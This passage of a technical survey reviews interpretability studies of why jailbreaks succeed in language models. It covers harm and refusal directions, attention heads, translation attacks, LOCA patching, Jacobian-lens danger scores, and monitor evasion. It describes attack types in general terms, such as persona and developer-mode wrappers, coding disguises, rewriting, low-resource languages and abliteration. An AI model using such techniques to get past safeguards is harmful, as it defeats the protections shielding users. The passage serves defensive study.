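The paper also covers two Llama 3 models, but its last column gives the same average and standard deviation for both, so at least one of those entries may be a mistake. In four of the five models above, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harm direction. They still stopped more jailbreaks than random vectors did, so the attacks also have something else in common. In MPT 7B, the vectors' effect seems to have depended little on harm recognition.

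These results show that the harm direction is useful for stopping jailbreaks, but they do not establish that jailbreaks work by suppressing it. Subtracting a jailbreak vector is partly equivalent to adding the harm direction, and Ball and colleagues had shown that adding this direction makes models refuse even harmless questions. In the example with h and w, adding 0.4 to h raises the result from 0.8 to 1.6 for both attacks, so the model refuses in both cases, although only one attack had changed h. The intervention also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by up to 16 percentage points in Qwen1.5 14B, where it stopped nearly every jailbreak.

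### Separating harm recognition from refusal

Because adding this harm direction causes refusal, it may contain part of the refusal signal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tries to separate harmfulness from refusal by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template that follows it. The researchers chose these positions after noticing that models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens after the request. This suggests that refusal sometimes forms at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request.

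The researchers sorted plain requests, without any jailbreak, into four groups by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. The refused harmful requests and the answered harmless requests each defined a cluster of activations, and the researchers checked which cluster the other two groups were closer to. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last template token, each group was instead closer to the cluster that had received the same response. Activations at the last request token therefore mainly reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

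The harm and refusal directions come from these two positions, and adding either one makes models refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

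The result for the harm direction is more convincing than the one for the refusal direction. If the harm direction only promoted refusals, there would be no obvious reason for it to produce "Certainly". But "No" is a negative word, so the refusal direction may have promoted it without affecting the model's judgement. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may simply produce words associated with refusal.

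On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal remained high for some types. A detector classified each prompt by whether its activation was closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It was 75% accurate on persuasive rewrites that had jailbroken a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. So in about three quarters of these successful attacks, Qwen2's activations still indicated that the request was harmful. The harm signal also hardly changed in models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests, so fine-tuning could change their behaviour without much affecting their recognition of harm.

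The harm direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. A single average harm direction, like the one Ball and colleagues removed from their vectors, may therefore capture only part of a model's harm recognition for a given request. If so, some of the effect that remained after the removal could still come from harm recognition.

### Different attacks leave different traces

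*HARC* applies the same separation to three types of attack on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average signals at layer 27 before the model starts its answer.

| Type of attack | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper that assigns the model a persona | high | low |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | lower than for harmless requests | high |
| Request disguised as a coding task | low | low |

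The persona wrapper fits the second explanation, and the coding disguise fits the first. The paper suggests that rewriting makes a request resemble educational or safety-related text, which would explain why the harm signal was weaker than for ordinary harmless requests. Strangely, these rewritten prompts still produced a strong refusal signal, even though the model answered them. A high projection on the refusal direction at one late layer evidently doesn't guarantee refusal, so a low one may not fully explain why an attack worked.

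The result also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and close to perpendicular by layer 27. If the same is true of the models Ball and colleagues studied, the drop in harm recognition they measured in middle layers could partly be a drop in the refusal signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity did not peak in the middle layers. Its results for rewriting are harder to interpret because the paper describes the rewritten prompts as having moderate to high projections on both directions in one analysis and a negative harm projection in another.

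The harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer. The researchers calculated separate directions from the first 32 tokens of harmful, harmless and refusing answers. With the persona wrapper and with rewriting, both the harm and refusal signals rose to about the level found in other harmful answers. With the coding disguise, they rose only partway. By then the model could be reacting to its own harmful text, so this doesn't show that it had recognized the harm in the request. The comparison also makes the signals look stronger, because the paper plots each attack at the token where its signal was strongest. Still, a signal that appears only after a compliant opening would come late, since Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens. *HARC* uses the signal from the answer in a training method that ties harm recognition more closely to refusal.

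### Attention heads under attack

The averages above don't show which parts of the network an attack affects. Arditi and colleagues had found that optimised suffixes interfere with how the refusal direction spreads across token positions. Attention is a natural place to look for the cause because it moves information between positions.

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) examined individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention component. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat against several kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes, rewriting and very long prompts filled with examples. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only those where the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak version. This left 176 pairs of original and jailbreak prompts for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

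Researchers calculated how much each head's output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction. They identified heads that responded differently to harmful and harmless requests, then checked how those heads responded to the jailbreak versions. In Llama-3, 80 of the 416 heads analysed distinguished harmful from harmless requests and responded similarly under attack. Another 21 responded more weakly and 17 more strongly. In Llama-2, the corresponding numbers were 43, 20 and 19 out of 480 heads. More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mostly in layers 5 to 12.

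Yin and colleagues next suppressed the first group of heads while the models processed plain harmful requests, to imitate what attacks do. The attack success rate rose from about zero to 99.5% in Llama-3 and 83.7% in Llama-2, and suppressing just eight heads produced most of the effect. The same intervention on randomly chosen heads gave rates of only 4.0% and 10.2%. Weakening a few early heads can therefore be enough to produce a harmful answer. Yin and colleagues don't argue that real attacks always work this way. Their intervention may also have been stronger than the suppression an actual attack causes, because it pushed the heads' outputs directly against refusal.

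They also measured how much each token in a jailbreak prompt contributed to a head's response. The words of the harmful request had small, similar effects on the weakened and strengthened heads. The wrapper accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups. Its median contribution was about −1.5 to the weakened heads and +1.5 to the strengthened ones, in units of each head's normal variation on harmless prompts.

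Yin and colleagues conclude that attacks bypass the model's safety signals without erasing them, and that the strengthened heads help preserve information about harm. But if those heads respond mostly to the wrapper, they may be detecting suspicious wording more than the harm in the request. The heads that responded to harmful requests in the same way with and without an attack are better evidence that harm recognition survives. However, the study measured their contribution to the refusal direction and had no separate harm direction, so it may show only that part of the refusal signal survives.

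The surviving signal was also weaker. In the middle layers, the average size of the heads' responses was 44% lower under attack than on plain harmful requests in Llama-2, and 28% lower in Llama-3. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced it by a further 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3. These averages include the size of responses both for and against refusal, so they don't measure how much support for refusal remained.

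Enough information survived to be useful for detection. On Llama-3, a detector that reads many of these responses scored an average of 0.888 out of 1 across ten sets of harmful and harmless prompts. WildGuard, a classifier trained for the purpose, scored 0.880. The detector scored only 0.752 on Llama-2.

### Harm that a model misses in other languages

Translation helps test the two explanations because the request keeps its meaning while the model's understanding of the language varies. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 17 languages besides English. They paired each request with a harmless one with the same structure and about the same length, and grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, which is designed for many languages.

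Llama's average attack success rate was about 8% in the top tier, which includes English and Spanish, and over 70% in the two lower tiers. It reached 100% in Yoruba. The study counted an attack as successful if the answer was coherent and a classifier did not label it a refusal, so these rates probably overstate how often the model gave useful harmful information. Nguyen and colleagues found a very large gap of this kind for translation attacks.

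A model could fail to refuse a translated request in two ways. Suppose it refuses when the second entry of an activation exceeds 2, and harmless requests produce (0, 0) in every language. A harmful request in English produces (1, 3), so the model refuses. In a second language, the same request produces (3, 1), which a probe could easily distinguish from (0, 0), but the second entry is too low to trigger refusal. In a third language, the request produces (0.1, 0.1), which leaves very little for a probe or the model to detect.

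Ifebi and colleagues report both patterns. They trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in each language. In the top three tiers, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.85 from the early layers onwards, even though the models answered many of the harmful requests in the third tier. In the lowest tier it was worse, and for Yoruba and Zulu it was close to chance in the late layers. The angle between the directions the probes used in English and in other languages was about 40 to 65 degrees in the top tier and 85 to 90 degrees in the lowest. Any remaining signal of harm in the lowest tier is therefore almost perpendicular to the English one, on which most refusal training probably relied.

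The researchers classified most of the failures as mixed, with both the harm and refusal signals weaker than in English. In a few failures in the lowest tier, the model did not represent the harm at all. They found no cases in which the model represented the harm strongly but something suppressed refusal. This is a weaker version of the second explanation than the persona wrapper suggests, because the harm signal is too weak or points the wrong way to trigger refusal, and nothing seems to block refusal itself.

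The study used probes and geometry to examine activations, but did not change them to see whether refusal returned. A probe trained separately for each language can pick up differences in wording that don't affect whether the model refuses. One result also fits poorly with the idea that refusal fails because too little harm signal reaches it. If that were the main cause, languages with stronger harm signals should also have stronger refusal signals. The two were positively correlated in Qwen (0.53) but negatively correlated in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68).

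Ifebi and colleagues also tested writing translated requests in a different alphabet and translating only the harmful words. They attribute the first attack's success to a loss of the harm signal and the second's to a disruption in how the model identifies the language. These explanations are more speculative because the probe and angle results they plot are only for ordinary translation.

### LOCA: explaining one jailbreak at a time

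If the cause varies with the attack, the model and the language, an average over many jailbreaks can obscure why any one of them worked. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, therefore study one successful jailbreak at a time. Their method, LOCA, replaces small parts of the model's activations on the jailbreak prompt with values from the original, refused request. It searches for the fewest replacements that make the model refuse again.

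This is a form of activation patching, which normally uses two prompts with the same structure so that each token has an obvious counterpart. A jailbreak prompt, however, may be many times longer than the request it contains. LOCA therefore stretches or shrinks the original request's sequence of activations to match the jailbreak prompt's length. If the request has 4 tokens and the jailbreak prompt has 8, each of the request's activations is the reference for two jailbreak tokens. If the jailbreak prompt is shorter, LOCA skips some of the request's activations. The template tokens after the user's message are the same in both prompts, so LOCA matches them one to one.

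LOCA then measures how close the model is to refusing by comparing its probabilities for the first token of its answer with its first-token probabilities when given the original request. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

Testing every possible replacement would take too long, because each token can change along thousands of sparse autoencoder directions. LOCA instead gives each one a first-order score, as in attribution patching but calculated separately for each token:

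d(i, v) = [gradient of the KL divergence at token i · v] × [(original activation − jailbreak activation) · v]

The dot is a dot product, as in a projection. The first bracket is a directional derivative, the rate at which the divergence changes as token i's activation moves along direction v. The second bracket is how far the replacement would move the activation along v. The replacement with the most negative score should bring the model closest to its original refusal.

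Suppose the activation at one token is (1, 4) in the jailbreak prompt and (3, 2) in the original, and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2). For the direction (1, 0), the score is −0.5 × (3 − 1) = −1. For (0, 1), it is 0.2 × (2 − 4) = −0.4. LOCA would choose the first direction and change the activation to (3, 4).

After each replacement, LOCA runs the model again, recalculates the gradients and chooses the next replacement. This matters when the effects of replacements overlap. Suppose A alone would lower the divergence by 1.0, B by 0.9 and C by 0.6. But A and B reverse the same change, so B lowers the divergence by only 0.1 once A is in place. A method that ranked the replacements only once would choose A and B, which together lower the divergence by 1.1. LOCA would choose A and then C, which together lower it by 1.6 if their effects are independent.

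First-order estimates can be wrong when the true effect is nonlinear, as in the saturation example. Kumar and Ahuja compared predicted and actual changes for 28,000 replacements in Llama-3.1-8B and found a correlation of 0.81. The errors were largest in layer 3, the earliest they tested, where the most layers remain to transform the change.

### How few changes restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja drew on 10,800 attack prompts from 35 methods. They kept cases where a classifier judged that the original request had failed and the jailbreak had succeeded. The exact sample behind the averages is unclear, because the caption to the main results gives 50 jailbreak requests, while the text gives 225 eligible pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 140 tested pairs for Gemma-3-27B.

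On Llama, LOCA needed an average of six to eight replacements in the early layers to restore the first token of the original refusal. By layer 7, it succeeded in every case within the limit of 20. The other models needed more replacements and deeper layers:

| Model | Average replacements | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6–8 | early layers |
| Gemma-3-27B | 9 | 36 onwards |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 22 |
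| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 10 |

Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 replacements. One was the attribution method of Yeo and colleagues, and the other ranks features by their effect on the refusal direction. Both average gradients over all the tokens and choose all their replacements at once. LOCA does neither, and it performed worse when Kumar and Ahuja removed these two differences. But neither earlier method was designed to explain individual jailbreaks, and Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both for the comparison.

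The location of the replacements changed with depth. In Llama's early layers, LOCA mostly chose tokens in the user's message, which includes any wrapper as well as the harmful request. It chose words and punctuation about equally. By the middle layers, it chose template tokens and punctuation more often. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar shift.

This fits the finding that harm information appears at the end of the request and refusal information at the end of the template. However, some shift of this kind would probably occur for any behaviour, because the model predicts its first word from the activation at the last template token. Information in the user's message has to reach that position before the final layer, so a change to an earlier token has fewer remaining layers in which to influence the answer.

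Kumar and Ahuja examined one request in detail. It asked about illegal firearms inside a wrapper that told Llama it was in a special developer mode. Two replacements in layer 11 restored refusal. The first, at a template token, strengthened a feature that is normally active after harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark, weakened a feature that is normally active after requests for computer code. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the wrapper suppressed a harm-related refusal signal and made the request look like ordinary programming work.

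In layer 3, the same jailbreak took five replacements, and the explanation was much less clear. The features were active on generic text, website notices and descriptions of chemical companies. The last replacement strengthened a feature labeled as associated with harmless questions, which should make refusal less likely if the label is right, but Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that feature.

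### What restoring refusal proves

A successful patch shows that the replaced values can affect refusal on that prompt. Copying a few values from the refused run into the jailbreak run, while changing nothing else, is enough to bring back the first word of the refusal. Patching is more specific than adding a refusal vector at every token, and it uses values from the model's response to the same request.

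If restoring a few activation values makes a jailbroken model refuse, that doesn't show that changing those values is how the attack succeeded. In the earlier example, the model refuses when two activation entries, a and b, add up to more than 1.5. If a jailbreak lowers both from 1 to 0.7, the total falls to 1.4 and the model answers. Restoring a raises the total to 1.7, so the model refuses and LOCA reports a single change. But lowering a alone would also have left the total at 1.7, so that change could not have caused the jailbreak by itself. Researchers could test the cause more directly by copying the jailbreak's values into the refused run and checking whether the model answers.

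The example also shows that the explanation may not be unique, since restoring b would work just as well. LOCA picks the replacement that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices, so a smaller set of replacements could exist.

LOCA's token matching is another problem. Kumar and Ahuja got about equally good results when they matched the tokens in the user's message at random. They suggest that most tokens in a harmful request carry similar safety information, so almost any of them can serve as a reference. If so, a patch at a wrapper token may insert a general sign of harm that was never at that position, instead of restoring something the attack removed. Patches at template tokens are easier to interpret because those tokens are identical in both prompts. Testing the same patches on a harmless request in the same wrapper would show whether they make the model refuse regardless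 of content.

The average of six also applies only to the first token of the answer. To check complete answers, Kumar and Ahuja used a classifier on 50 Llama cases. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other methods, but this was after all 20 replacements, so it doesn't confirm that six are enough to prevent a harmful answer. The first token can also be misleading. In 10% of Llama's eligible cases, the original refusal and the harmful answer began with the same word. One wrapper, for example, led the model to write a refusal and then a second, compliant answer. Because the opening already looks like a refusal in such cases, LOCA has almost nothing to correct.

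## Jacobian lens readings of danger recognition

LOCA and the other gradient methods described so far measure how a model responds to small changes around one prompt. The Jacobian lens, which a group at Anthropic introduced in July 2026, averages such measurements over many ordinary texts and uses the average to translate an activation into words. If words such as "illegal" rank near the top after the model reads a request but before it writes anything, the model has probably registered that the request is harmful. Several studies have since used the lens to compare how well different models recognize danger.

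### How the lens turns an activation into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) begin by running an ordinary text through a model. For an activation at a chosen layer, they calculate the Jacobian of the final-layer activations at the same position and at every later position. They do this for all positions in 1,000 texts that resemble the model's training data and average the results:

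J_ℓ = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at layer ℓ and position t), over all texts and all t′ ≥ t

This produces one square matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by the matrix and then treat the result as the model treats a real final activation:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's last rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that scores every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The tokens with the highest probabilities are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text.

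An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and scores the activation directly. It assumes that all layers represent words the way the last layer does. Suppose a vocabulary contains only "sorry" and "sure", which the model scores by the first and second entries of the final activation. For a middle-layer activation of (1, 2), the logit lens ranks "sure" first. But if the later layers swap the two entries on average, the Jacobian lens turns (1, 2) into (2, 1) and ranks "sorry" first.

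Gurnee and colleagues tested whether these readings affect what a model says. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model named it. When they swapped the lens direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. They then split each concept's full activation pattern into a part made up of a few lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, although the first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance.

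These experiments give the lens better causal support than most ways of reading activations. They also show that the lens leaves out most of what an activation contains, so a model could represent harm in a form that never appears in the readings. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they only show the next word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also lists this restriction to certain layers as a limitation. Another limitation it lists is that the lens works mainly on single tokens, and a dangerous substance whose name takes three tokens therefore has no entry of its own.

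### Averaged and prompt-specific Jacobians

A Jacobian calculated on one prompt combines the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with how it uses the concept in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many texts to isolate the general tendency, and *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, uses an averaged Jacobian for the same reason.

Suppose raising one activation entry by 1 raises the score of "illegal" by 3 in texts about law and has no effect in recipes. If half the texts are about law and half are recipes, the lens uses the average rate of 1.5. It therefore understates the entry's effect in a legal text and shows an effect in a recipe where there is none. A gradient calculated on the prompt itself would be correct in both cases, at least for small changes. But saturation on the prompt being read doesn't flatten the averaged rates,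 so the lens can still rank "sorry" first when a model is almost certain to refuse.

A lens reading therefore doesn't measure how sensitive refusal is to a prompt's wording, and it can't show which change to the prompt would make the model answer. Finding a refusal-escape direction requires the local Jacobian.

Multiplying a whole activation by average rates also treats the rest of the network as linear. For example, if a word's score depended on the square of an entry whose average was zero, the average rate would be zero and the lens would miss the connection. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout of an activation and describes how the two differ when the network is nonlinear or the activations aren't Gaussian.

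### JADR

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, used the lens to build a test called Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition (JADR). It has four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the model and record the activation at the last position before the answer begins, in every layer.
2. List the 100 tokens that the lens ranks highest at each layer.
3. Count how many belong to a fixed list of 170 safety words, such as "illegal", "dangerous", "cannot" and "apologize", and add up the counts across layers. The list includes words in several languages.
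4. Calculate the AUROC of these totals for harmful against harmless prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues call this SafetyAUC.

The harmful prompts were 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. The harmless ones were 320 prompts that sound alarming but ask for nothing harmful, 250 from XSTest and 70 from a similar set, OKTest. A model that reacted only to alarming words would therefore score poorly. In Gemma 2 9B, harmful prompts produced an average of 525 safety words across 41 layers, compared with 99 for harmless prompts.

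JADR needs only one run of the model per prompt and no judge, because the model doesn't write an answer. To compare the scores with behaviour, Prosvirnin and colleagues separately generated answers to the harmful requests and rated them with StrongREJECT's grader, a small trained model. They counted an answer as a refusal if its start contained a typical refusal phrase.

| Model | SafetyAUC | Harmful answers | Refusals |
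|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 6.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B abliterated | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% |

The abliterated model is a version of Qwen3-4B whose refusal direction someone has removed. SafeRL is a version with additional safety training.

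### How well SafetyAUC matches behaviour

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two scores order the same items, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the opposite order. We rank the six models by SafetyAUC and by harmful-answer rate, then square the difference between each model's two ranks. The squares add up to 48, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 48) / (6 × 35) = −0.37. Models with higher SafetyAUC tended to give fewer harmful answers, but the relationship was weak. With only six models, the correlation would have to reach about −0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

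Four of the six scores lie between 0.973 and 0.979 with overlapping confidence intervals, so the order of those four models means little. But the same four models gave harmful answers to between 2.2% and 34.5% of requests. SafetyAUC identified the abliterated model and, less clearly, the smallest one, but it couldn't distinguish the others. JADR also has a version that gives more weight to words near the top of each list. This version reverses the order of Gemma and Qwen3-4B and changes the correlation to −0.31.

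SafeRL fits the pattern worst, and leaving it out would change the correlation to −0.70. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute its high rate of harmful answers to its training, which rewarded both safety and helpfulness and penalized unnecessary refusals. The model usually tells the user that the request is illegal and then offers an alternative. The phrase search found no refusals in such answers, and Prosvirnin and colleagues suggest that the grader mistook the long alternatives for harmful instructions. But elsewhere in the paper, they cite SafeRL as an example of a model that recognizes danger and still discloses harmful information. Someone would have to read the answers to find out whether the 34.5% is largely a grading error, as the first explanation implies, or much of the harm is real, as the second implies.

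The comparison also involves only plain requests, with no attack applied, although Prosvirnin and colleagues present JADR as a tool for studying jailbreak robustness. A model might recognize the harm in nearly every plain request and still miss it in one disguised as a coding task, as *HARC* found for Llama-3.1-8B.

Compressing the models' weights to 8 bits changed SafetyAUC by at most 0.011. With 4 bits, SafetyAUC fell by 0.041 in Qwen3-1.7B, but the share of harmful answers also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%. In the abliterated model, 4-bit compression raised SafetyAUC by 0.086, and harmful answers fell from 90.4% to 87.5%. Prosvirnin and colleagues recommend holding back a compressed model for further testing if its SafetyAUC has clearly fallen. Such a fall may indicate a change inside the model, but in Qwen3-1.7B it didn't come with more harmful answers.

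### Recognizing harm or preparing to refuse

JADR's safety list contains words that describe harm, such as "illegal", and words that begin refusals, such as "cannot" and "apologize". A high count could mean that the model recognizes the harm, that it is about to refuse, or both. The measurement position makes these harder to tell apart, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the last template token mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

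On harmful prompts, the abliterated model's lens readings contained an average of 18.5 safety words, compared with 442 for the original Qwen3-4B. Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that the abliterated model's internal distinction between harmful and harmless prompts is weak. But removing the refusal direction should make a model less likely to produce words like "cannot" or "apologize" whether or not it still recognizes harm. Scoring these refusal words separately from words about danger would help to show which explanation is correct.

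JADR's list of compliance words has a similar problem. A model that complies more readily with harmless requests should have more of these words on harmless prompts. Gemma refused 95.8% of harmful requests but had more compliance words on harmful prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues attribute this to polite refusals, which often offer help with something else.

### Transport amplification

In October 2026, Mosafer (2026), in *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space*, applied a similar test to four pairs of small models, each consisting of a base model and its tuned version. The study used the same harmful requests, the 250 XSTest prompts and a new English list of 108 safety words. It also introduced transport amplification, which measures how strongly a layer's averaged Jacobian carries a safety direction through to the model's word scores:

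A_ℓ = ‖W_U J_ℓ d_ℓ‖ / median of ‖W_U J_ℓ v‖ over 64 random directions v

The safety direction d_ℓ is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts, scaled to length 1. The random directions also have length 1, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If W_U J_ℓ triples the first entry of an activation and leaves the second unchanged, a safety direction of (1, 0) becomes (3, 0), which has length 3. The median length for random directions is √5, or about 2.24, so the amplification is 3 / 2.24 = 1.34.

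This measure is meant to distinguish information that can affect a model's words from information that is merely present. Linear probes can't make that distinction. In ten base and tuned models, the best probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of at least 0.994, regardless of how often the model refused. Differences in length and phrasing between the two sets of prompts may explain some of that success, but it suggests that a model can have information about the danger despite a poor lens score.

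| Model | SafetyAUC: base | SafetyAUC: tuned | Peak amplification: base | Peak amplification: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.697 | 0.581 | 2.78 | 2.79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.485 | 0.467 | 2.58 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.665 | 0.564 | 1.69 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.530 | 0.790 | 1.70 | 1.35 |

Tuning raised SafetyAUC only in the largest of these pairs. In two bigger pairs, it rose from 0.903 to 0.954 (Qwen3-4B) and from 0.582 to 0.965 (Gemma 2 9B). The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tuned models were prompted with a chat template and the base models were not. SafetyAUC was therefore measured at a template token in the tuned models and at the last token of the request in the base models.

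Amplification was only weakly related to SafetyAUC. The tuned 1.5B model had the highest SafetyAUC in the table and the lowest peak amplification. Within each model, the correlation between a layer's amplification and its SafetyAUC ranged from −0.06 to 0.29. One likely reason is that amplification counts changes in the scores of all words, so a direction that strongly affects punctuation would also have high amplification.

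Mosafer then tested whether amplification has a causal role by adding the safety direction to activations or subtracting it. If amplification made danger readable, adding the direction at a strongly amplifying layer should have raised SafetyAUC. In the tuned 1.5B model, doing so lowered SafetyAUC from 0.787 to 0.761, while subtracting the direction raised it to 0.807. Across layers, the steering effect correlated with amplification at −0.47 in the tuned model and close to zero in the base model. Mosafer concludes that amplification is descriptive, not causal. However, the experiment measured the effect on lens readings, so it leaves open whether amplification matters for refusal.

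### When refusal rises and SafetyAUC falls

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of safety training, because tuning also teaches them many other things. Mosafer therefore trained the four base models on 2,424 pairs of answers, in which the refusal was preferred and the compliant answer rejected.

| Base model | Training runs | Refusals of harmful requests: before | After | SafetyAUC: before | After |
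|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 3 | 0% | 64% | 0.668 | 0.758 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 3 | 2% | 64% | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 5% | 96% | 0.728 | 0.541 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 28% | 99% | 0.537 | 0.634 |

In the 0.5B model, refusal became nearly universal while SafetyAUC fell almost to chance. Mosafer considers this the paper's sharpest finding and takes it as evidence that training can produce refusals without making the recognition of danger more accessible.

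Another explanation is that the model learned to refuse too much. If it also prepared to refuse harmless prompts, refusal words would appear in the readings for both sets, and SafetyAUC would approach 0.5 even if the model could tell the sets apart. The refusal rates in the table cover only harmful requests, so they can't rule this out.

The fall in SafetyAUC is also less certain than the rise in refusal. It comes from one training run with a starting score of 0.728, while the same base model averaged 0.665 in the main comparison. Mosafer estimated each lens from 100 short Wikipedia passages using random vectors, which adds noise. In early tests, refitting the lens changed one model's score from 0.479 to 0.828.

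Mosafer also tested whether such readings could serve as an alarm against attacks, and found that attackers can often evade monitors of this kind.

### Does the choice of words matter?

Prosvirnin and colleagues acknowledge that their word counts depend on the word list, but state that the AUROC is robust to changes in the list because it depends only on how the prompts rank. This argument works if a new list changes every prompt's count in the same proportion, but adding or removing words can change the ranking. Suppose a harmful prompt produces "illegal" five times and "sorry" once, while a harmless one produces "illegal" once and "sorry" four times. The harmful prompt ranks higher when both words are on the list (6 to 5) but lower when "illegal" is removed (1 to 4).

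To measure this effect, Mosafer recalculated the scores with 200 random halves of the safety list. SafetyAUC changed by up to 0.37. The tuned 1.5B model still scored higher than its base version with all 200 halves, but in the other three pairs, the original order held with only 54 to 109. SafetyAUC fell during the 0.5B training run with only 105 of the 200 halves.

Removing half the words is a severe test, and most of the affected models already scored close to chance. Stronger models seem less sensitive to the choice of words. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.975 with JADR's list and 0.965 with Mosafer's, although the two studies also fitted the lens differently and used slightly different harmless prompts. Prosvirnin and colleagues' claim may therefore hold for models with a clear signal, but it gives little reason to trust small differences, such as those among JADR's top four models. JADR's list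 also had an advantage because it contained only words that had appeared in the readings of the models being tested.

### DangerLens

A fixed list can't account for what a word means in a particular request. In October, *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduced DangerLens, which instead uses a second language model to judge each word together with the request. Unlike JADR, DangerLens looks for harmful goals and the means of achieving them, such as "phishing", and counts warnings and refusals separately.

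The researchers trained Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters in two ways. One version of each model received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to give harmful answers to the same 1,000 requests and then received the same safety training. Afterwards, both versions gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of the requests in a standard benchmark.

Yang, Yan and colleagues then read the 20 highest-ranked lens tokens at four points in each model's answers to 800 harmful requests, focusing on the middle and later layers. The judge saw only the request, its hazard category and the candidate word, so it couldn't favour one version of the model. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 107 of 110 words it had labelled as concrete hazards.

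When models with earlier harmful training refused, their lens lists contained more hazard words than those of models without it. Averaged over three training runs, the difference was about 0.07 words per list in the 0.5B model, 0.11 in the 4B model and 0.07 in the 7B model. For the 4B model, that is about one extra hazard word in every nine lists of 20 words. The difference was small but appeared at all three model sizes. It also varied with the lens. The researchers tested alternative lenses on one run per model size. In the 4B run, the difference was 0.12 with a lens fitted to each version of the model, 0.05 with the logit lens and 0.30 with a single lens fitted to the original model.

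Next, the researchers trained both versions on harmful examples and measured how quickly unsafe behaviour returned. The table shows the share of benchmark requests that produced harmful answers after 200 examples.

| Model size | Safety training only | Harmful training, then safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 4B | 32.9% | 44.8% |
| 7B | 43.3% | 47.3% |

The models with earlier harmful training usually relapsed more, although the gap in the 4B model disappeared after 800 examples. Two models that refuse equally often can therefore differ both in their lens readings and in how well their refusals survive further training. But the earlier harmful training could have caused both differences without the hazard words contributing to the relapse. The experiment also assumes an attacker who can change the model's weights, so it doesn't show whether models with more hazard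 words in their lens readings are easier to jailbreak through the prompt.

### Lens readings during a forced opening

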